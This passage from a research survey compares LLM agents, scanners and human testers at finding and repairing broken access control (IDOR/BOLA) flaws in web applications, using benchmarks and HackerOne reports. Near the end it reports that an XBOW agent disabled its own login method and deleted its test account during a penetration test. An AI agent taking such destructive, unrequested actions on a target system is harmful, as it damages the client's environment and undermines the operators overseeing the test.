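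However, half of the versions in this test were vulnerable. With the same error rates, Claude Code's precision would be only about 15% on an application with 220 endpoints, five of them flawed, because false alarms would far outnumber the real flaws it found. Its precision could be higher in practice, because the recently repaired code in this test may be harder to judge than ordinary code. Sending a request to each suspected endpoint would remove the false alarms in which a hidden check blocks the attack, but not those in which the application intentionally allows the access.

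### Repairing the flaw

To repair a flaw, a model has to know who should keep access as well as who should lose it. If it lets only the patient read a visit, it will stop Omar from reading Lena's visit but will also lock out Ruth. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* that this makes repair harder than detection, because developers seldom write down the intended policy.

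Another benchmark called BAC-Bench, unrelated to the one used for ABSENTIA, contains 46 published flaws from six applications and tests whether a model can fix a flaw it has been told about. A repair succeeds only if the known attack fails and legitimate users can still do what they could before. The benchmark checks both conditions by running the application, looking for planted markers and inspecting the database.

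Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, repaired 79.0% of the flaws on average, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, repaired 76.8%. Eight models that had to write a repair in a single response averaged 37.7%. These models saw only the files that the developers had changed in the official repair, and the researchers could not apply more than a third of their patches because of formatting errors.

When the models could correct those errors, 96.1% of patches applied, but only 51.2% of attempts produced a successful repair. About 57% blocked the attack and 77% preserved legitimate functions. When the models could also request any file in the application, the success rate rose to 66.0%. Liu and colleagues found that when patches failed, the models had often misunderstood the application's data, put the check in the wrong place or treated only a symptom.

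In one case, Kimi K2.7-Code had to write a patch to stop disabled users of XWiki, a program for shared documents, from reactivating their own accounts. The patch was based on the right policy but did not enforce it, because it checked a property called `disabled`, which XWiki does not have. XWiki records the status under `active`, a property defined in a file that the model had not read.

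## Which real bugs do the tools reach, and how do they compare with human testers?

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) collected 200 access-control reports from HackerOne, which hosts such programmes, and confirmed 84 as BOLA. In 39 of the 84, the attacker could change, delete or trigger something that belonged to another user. Replay tools have particular trouble with these flaws. In the BACScan comparison, Autorize found 54% of the modification violations, compared with 85% of the read violations.

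### What people find

Kaur searched HackerOne's public archive for reports tagged "IDOR" or "Improper Access Control" and published between January 2021 and January 2026, then took the 200 with the most upvotes. A first filter removed 78 reports that named no specific object, showed no access to somebody else's object or gave no technical detail. Kaur fully classified 107 of the remaining 122, and 84 met the definition of BOLA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the reports using fixed definitions, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. As a check, Kaur sorted 20 reports without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on 17.

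The 84 confirmed reports fall into six families.

| Family | Reports | Share | What the attacker does | A reported case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action on an object | 35 | 41.7% | Changes, deletes or triggers something that belongs to another user | Deleting another person's Mozilla account |
| Direct reference | 31 | 36.9% | Reads another user's object by supplying its identifier | Reading a Nextcloud user's out-of-office details, including a phone number |
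| Tenant isolation | 7 | 8.3% | Reaches the data of another organisation that uses the same software | Reading other organisations' private bug reports on HackerOne itself |
| Workflow context | 5 | 6.0% | Uses access that should have ended when an object's status changed | Reading the details of a removed customer as a staff member on Shopify |
| Chained disclosure | 4 | 4.8% | Gets an identifier from one endpoint and uses it at another | Collecting 2,000 document identifiers from a US Department of Defense system, then downloading the files |
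| Object rebinding | 2 | 2.4% | Alters the field that says who owns an object | Transferring money out of another user's account in Cosmos, a blockchain system |

Kaur concludes that the platform's tags greatly overstate the amount of BOLA, since only 42% of the tagged reports qualified. The remaining 58% is not the error rate of the IDOR tag, because only 62 of the 200 reports had that tag. The other 138 had the broader "Improper Access Control" tag, which can correctly describe a login bypass or a function-level flaw. Kaur does not give separate results for the two tags. About 35 reports (18%) described another class of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting, for which both tags would be wrong.

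Disclosed reports are not a random sample of bugs. A company must run a public programme and agree to publish the report, and ranking by upvotes favours reports that attracted attention. Only one of the 84 reports came from financial services, while 22 came from two programmes, HackerOne's own and the Department of Defense's. When Kaur gave all 29 programmes equal weight, direct reference moved ahead of action on an object, by 37.5% to 32.4%, and workflow context rose to 10.6%. The reports also leave out bugs that a company's own testers and scanners had already caught. A quarter of the 84 reports implied access to another user's object without demonstrating it.

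Kaur estimates that a scanner could find between a fifth and a quarter of these flaws just by counting identifiers up and down. The estimate applies to tools that guess identifiers, such as DAST-AI, but not to two-account tests.

### Which designs could send the request

The next table shows whether each type of tool could produce the request that exposes a flaw. The entries are inferred from the designs described in earlier sections, and nobody has measured them. The replay tool is like Autorize, the specification-driven tool is like BOLABuster or Cloudflare's scanner, and the traffic-driven tool is like BACFuzz. The table does not cover whether the tool would recognise the result as a flaw.

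| Family | Replay tool | Specification-driven tool | Traffic-driven tool | Free agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action on an object | Yes for changes. A recorded deletion has already removed the object | Yes. It creates a new object as the owner before the attack | Yes. It puts another user's identifier into a recorded request | Yes, if it tries the endpoint and has not already removed the object |
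| Direct reference | Yes, if somebody opened the object during recording | Yes, if the specification lists the endpoint and a source for the identifier | Yes, if the identifier appeared in another account's traffic | Yes, if it tries the endpoint |
| Tenant isolation | Yes, with logins from two organisations | Yes, with logins from two organisations | Yes, with recordings from two organisations | Yes, if it has or can create accounts in two organisations |
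| Workflow context | Only if a person changes the object's status before the replay | Unlikely. The step that ends access supplies no identifier, so the tool has no reason to include it | Unlikely. The tool treats access it recorded earlier as permitted | Yes, if it ends the access and then tries again |
| Chained disclosure | The second request only | The second request, and the first if the specification shows the leaked identifier | The second request, if the identifier is in the recording | Both requests |
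| Object rebinding | Only if the owner's normal request already contains the field | Yes, if the specification lists the field | Yes, if the field appears in the recording | Yes, and it can also guess an undocumented field |

The workflow row shows the clearest difference between the designs. To test whether withdrawing a share works at the clinic, Lena shares a visit with Omar, Omar opens it, Lena withdraws the share and Omar tries to open the visit again. A specification-driven tool starts from the endpoint for reading a visit and works back to the endpoints that supply a visit number. The endpoint for withdrawing a share supplies none, so it never enters the dependency tree. A traffic-driven tool that recorded Omar opening the visit would still treat it as one he may see after the withdrawal.

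When testing for chained disclosure, a two-account tool already has the owner's identifier, so it can find the missing check at the second endpoint without finding the leak at the first. But the leak determines whether a real attacker could use the flaw. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues set aside some of their findings on live websites because an attacker had no way to get the identifier.

The first three families account for 73 of the 84 reports, or 87%. All four designs could send the necessary request for nearly all of these, given the right accounts and an object that still exists. Yet the best agent on AnonVul, the benchmark of disguised real bugs, succeeded in only 23% of its attempts. A tool also has to reach the right endpoint and work out that the access breaks a rule, and it probably fails at these steps far more often than at forming the request.

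Kaur's definition leaves out function-level flaws, such as Omar calling `GET /patients`. It includes ten cases in which a user called a permitted endpoint and reached an object belonging to someone with a higher role. In one, an ordinary Nextcloud user could delete an administrator's external storage. A tester who compares only two ordinary users would miss these cases.

### Applications written by AI

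AI now writes much of the code that these tools test. The security company Theori used its scanner, Xint, to look for flaws in the source code of 28 AI-written applications, and published the results in July 2026 as *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 of the applications from scratch. These were small, and included link shorteners based on a careful specification and message boards based on a casual request. The 28th was Gnuboard7, a large content-management system that AI had rewritten from older code to make it more secure.

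The scans produced 8,827 raw detections. Xint automatically merged duplicates, leaving 513 distinct findings, and further checks reduced these to 434. The table shows how the findings divide between the small applications and the large one.

| | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw detections | 2,160 | 6,667 |
| After merging duplicates | 260 | 253 |
| Confirmed | 196 | 238 |
| Authorization or IDOR | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |

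Theori had expected the small applications to be full of IDORs, but the models usually added the simple ownership checks, such as the one that stops a user from editing someone else's post. Theori's hypothesis for the higher share in Gnuboard7 is that a single ownership check is easy to write, but in a large application the same rule has to hold across hundreds of endpoints and depends on who is asking and on the state of the object, so the model misses a few. In the report's example, a user who manages one message board can also edit another. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models do best on well-documented flaws, which also take less context to recognise and fix.

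The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because only one application, Gnuboard7, was large. Unlike the others, Gnuboard7 also began as human-written code. Part of the gap in IDOR shares comes from differences in how often the tools found resource exhaustion flaws, which let an attacker overload a server. These made up 71 of the 196 findings in the small applications but only 22 of the 238 in Gnuboard7. Without them, the IDOR share would be 18% in the small applications and 31% in Gnuboard7.

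The meaning of "confirmed" is also unclear. One page of the report describes the 434 findings as proven exploitable by working attacks, while another describes them as "not exploit-proven", with verdicts based on evidence in the code. Someone rechecked each finding against the source, but the code may not show whether the developers meant to allow the access.

### Comparisons with human testers

Nobody has published a study that compares human testers, a replay tool and a model-driven tool on the same applications. Carettoni and Trummer deliberately left people and conventional scanners out of their comparison of XBOW and Aikido, and suggest adding both in future research. Such a study is feasible, because *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared two kinds of manual testing with automatic scanners on one large Java application.

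*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of people and agents. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to several agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directs a changing team of helpers, and another component rechecks each finding. The professionals worked for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Findings earned higher scores if they were serious or technically difficult.

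| Place out of 15 | Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. But the study has no result for cross-user flaws. None of the findings it lists has IDOR or BOLA in its title, and most concern default passwords, outdated software or services open to anyone. The closest finding is probably one professional's discovery of an endpoint that revealed all the department's students and staff, including their home addresses.

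The ten professionals' reports were far more reliable: 69 of 71 were valid, against 15 of 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, counting duplicates as invalid. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked because the server responded with a 200 status code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen this at once. A tool that judges cross-user probes by status code can make the same mistake.

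An older comparison did include access control. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), written by XBOW's founder, reports that five professionals had 40 hours to attempt the company's 104 benchmark tasks, at least 24 of which involve IDOR or privilege escalation. The most experienced professional solved 85%, the same as XBOW's system, which took 28 minutes. The next best professional solved 59%. XBOW was testing its own product, and de Moor gives no separate score for access control. Every task contained a flag, so neither the professionals nor the system had to decide whether an access was forbidden.

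Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes ten tasks modelled on real incidents, one of them an IDOR at an airline whose API documentation was exposed. An experienced tester solved all ten. Three models from 2025 each solved nine, including the IDOR, at a cost of less than a dollar per success on that task. The report doesn't give the tester's times, and one IDOR is little evidence about IDORs in general. When the agents had to search the whole domain instead of one site, they solved fewer tasks and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz, which sells cloud security software, observed that the tester narrowed the search after finding a promising sign, while the agents kept jumping between sites.

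The claims that favour AI most strongly on authorization come from Aikido, which sells AI penetration tests. Its customer story *Cope* is about a Swedish consultancy whose financial platform is used by several organisations. Manual testers had spent 120 hours on the platform and reported nothing. Aikido's product then found several authorization flaws, some of them serious, in about two hours. The consultancy had given it the source code and described which roles and organisations should have access to what. The story doesn't mention whether the manual testers had the same information.

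Shah makes a similar claim for Aikido in *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark*, reporting that AI found IDORs that manual testers had missed across four applications in use. The AI could read the source code, while the manual testers had limited access. Every agent on AnonVul did better with the code than without it, so some of Aikido's advantage probably came from that access. A customer story is also likely to describe one of the better results, but it is still good evidence that a long manual test can miss authorization flaws in a large application.

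### Time and labour

Siemba sells automated IDOR tests for APIs. According to Help Net Security's *Siemba brings continuous IDOR testing to production APIs*, which relays the company's claims, the product can test 200 endpoints in under an hour, while a person typically needs days or weeks. The customer supplies a specification or similar file and a set of identifiers, so the tool does not have to find out which endpoint produces them. It judges each response by its content rather than its status code. The article does not mention a language model, and Siemba gives no figures for flaws found, flaws missed or false alarms.

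The estimate of days or weeks assumes that a person tests the API one endpoint at a time. A fairer comparison would be with a tester using Autorize, which repeats every request as a second user while the tester browses. Siemba's product would still have the advantage of covering endpoints the tester never opens and running again after each change.

Siemba leaves function-level authorization, chained attacks and subtle privilege boundaries to its human testers. Chained attacks are hard to automate, though they made up only 4 of Kaur's 84 cases. Function-level authorization is a more surprising choice because replay tools already test much of it, although someone still has to decide which functions each role should have.

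Vendors' estimates of human labour vary widely. Theori's report says that Xint needed about 40 minutes per application, including validation, and that a person would need at least a day. The company's announcement, *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026), says that a similar analysis of one code base would take a team of experienced testers weeks. Neither estimate of human time comes from a timed test.

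Lin, Jones and colleagues report that ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on the average US salary. But the ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional. The agents' figures don't include the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, or of the university IT employee who monitored the network.

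Setting up and supervising a commercial test takes time too. Carettoni and Trummer chose the $4,000 option from each company. They started both of Aikido's tests with less than 20 minutes of preparation, and each finished within nine hours. XBOW's test of Fider, a program for collecting user feedback, took six days because it stopped several times. The agent once disabled the login method it was using and once deleted its own test account, mistakes a human tester would probably have avoided. The server also stopped responding twice.

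Checking the results can cost more than producing them. A reviewer spent 426 minutes on XBOW's findings for Fider, or about 18 minutes each. At that rate, checking the 77 reports that ABSENTIA produced per application would take about 23 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost nearly $1,400, more than 30 times the $44 cost of a typical run. This is a rough estimate, because XBOW's findings covered many kinds of flaws and came with steps for reproducing them. An ambiguous IDOR can take much longer to check, and Muñoz found that one took about an hour.
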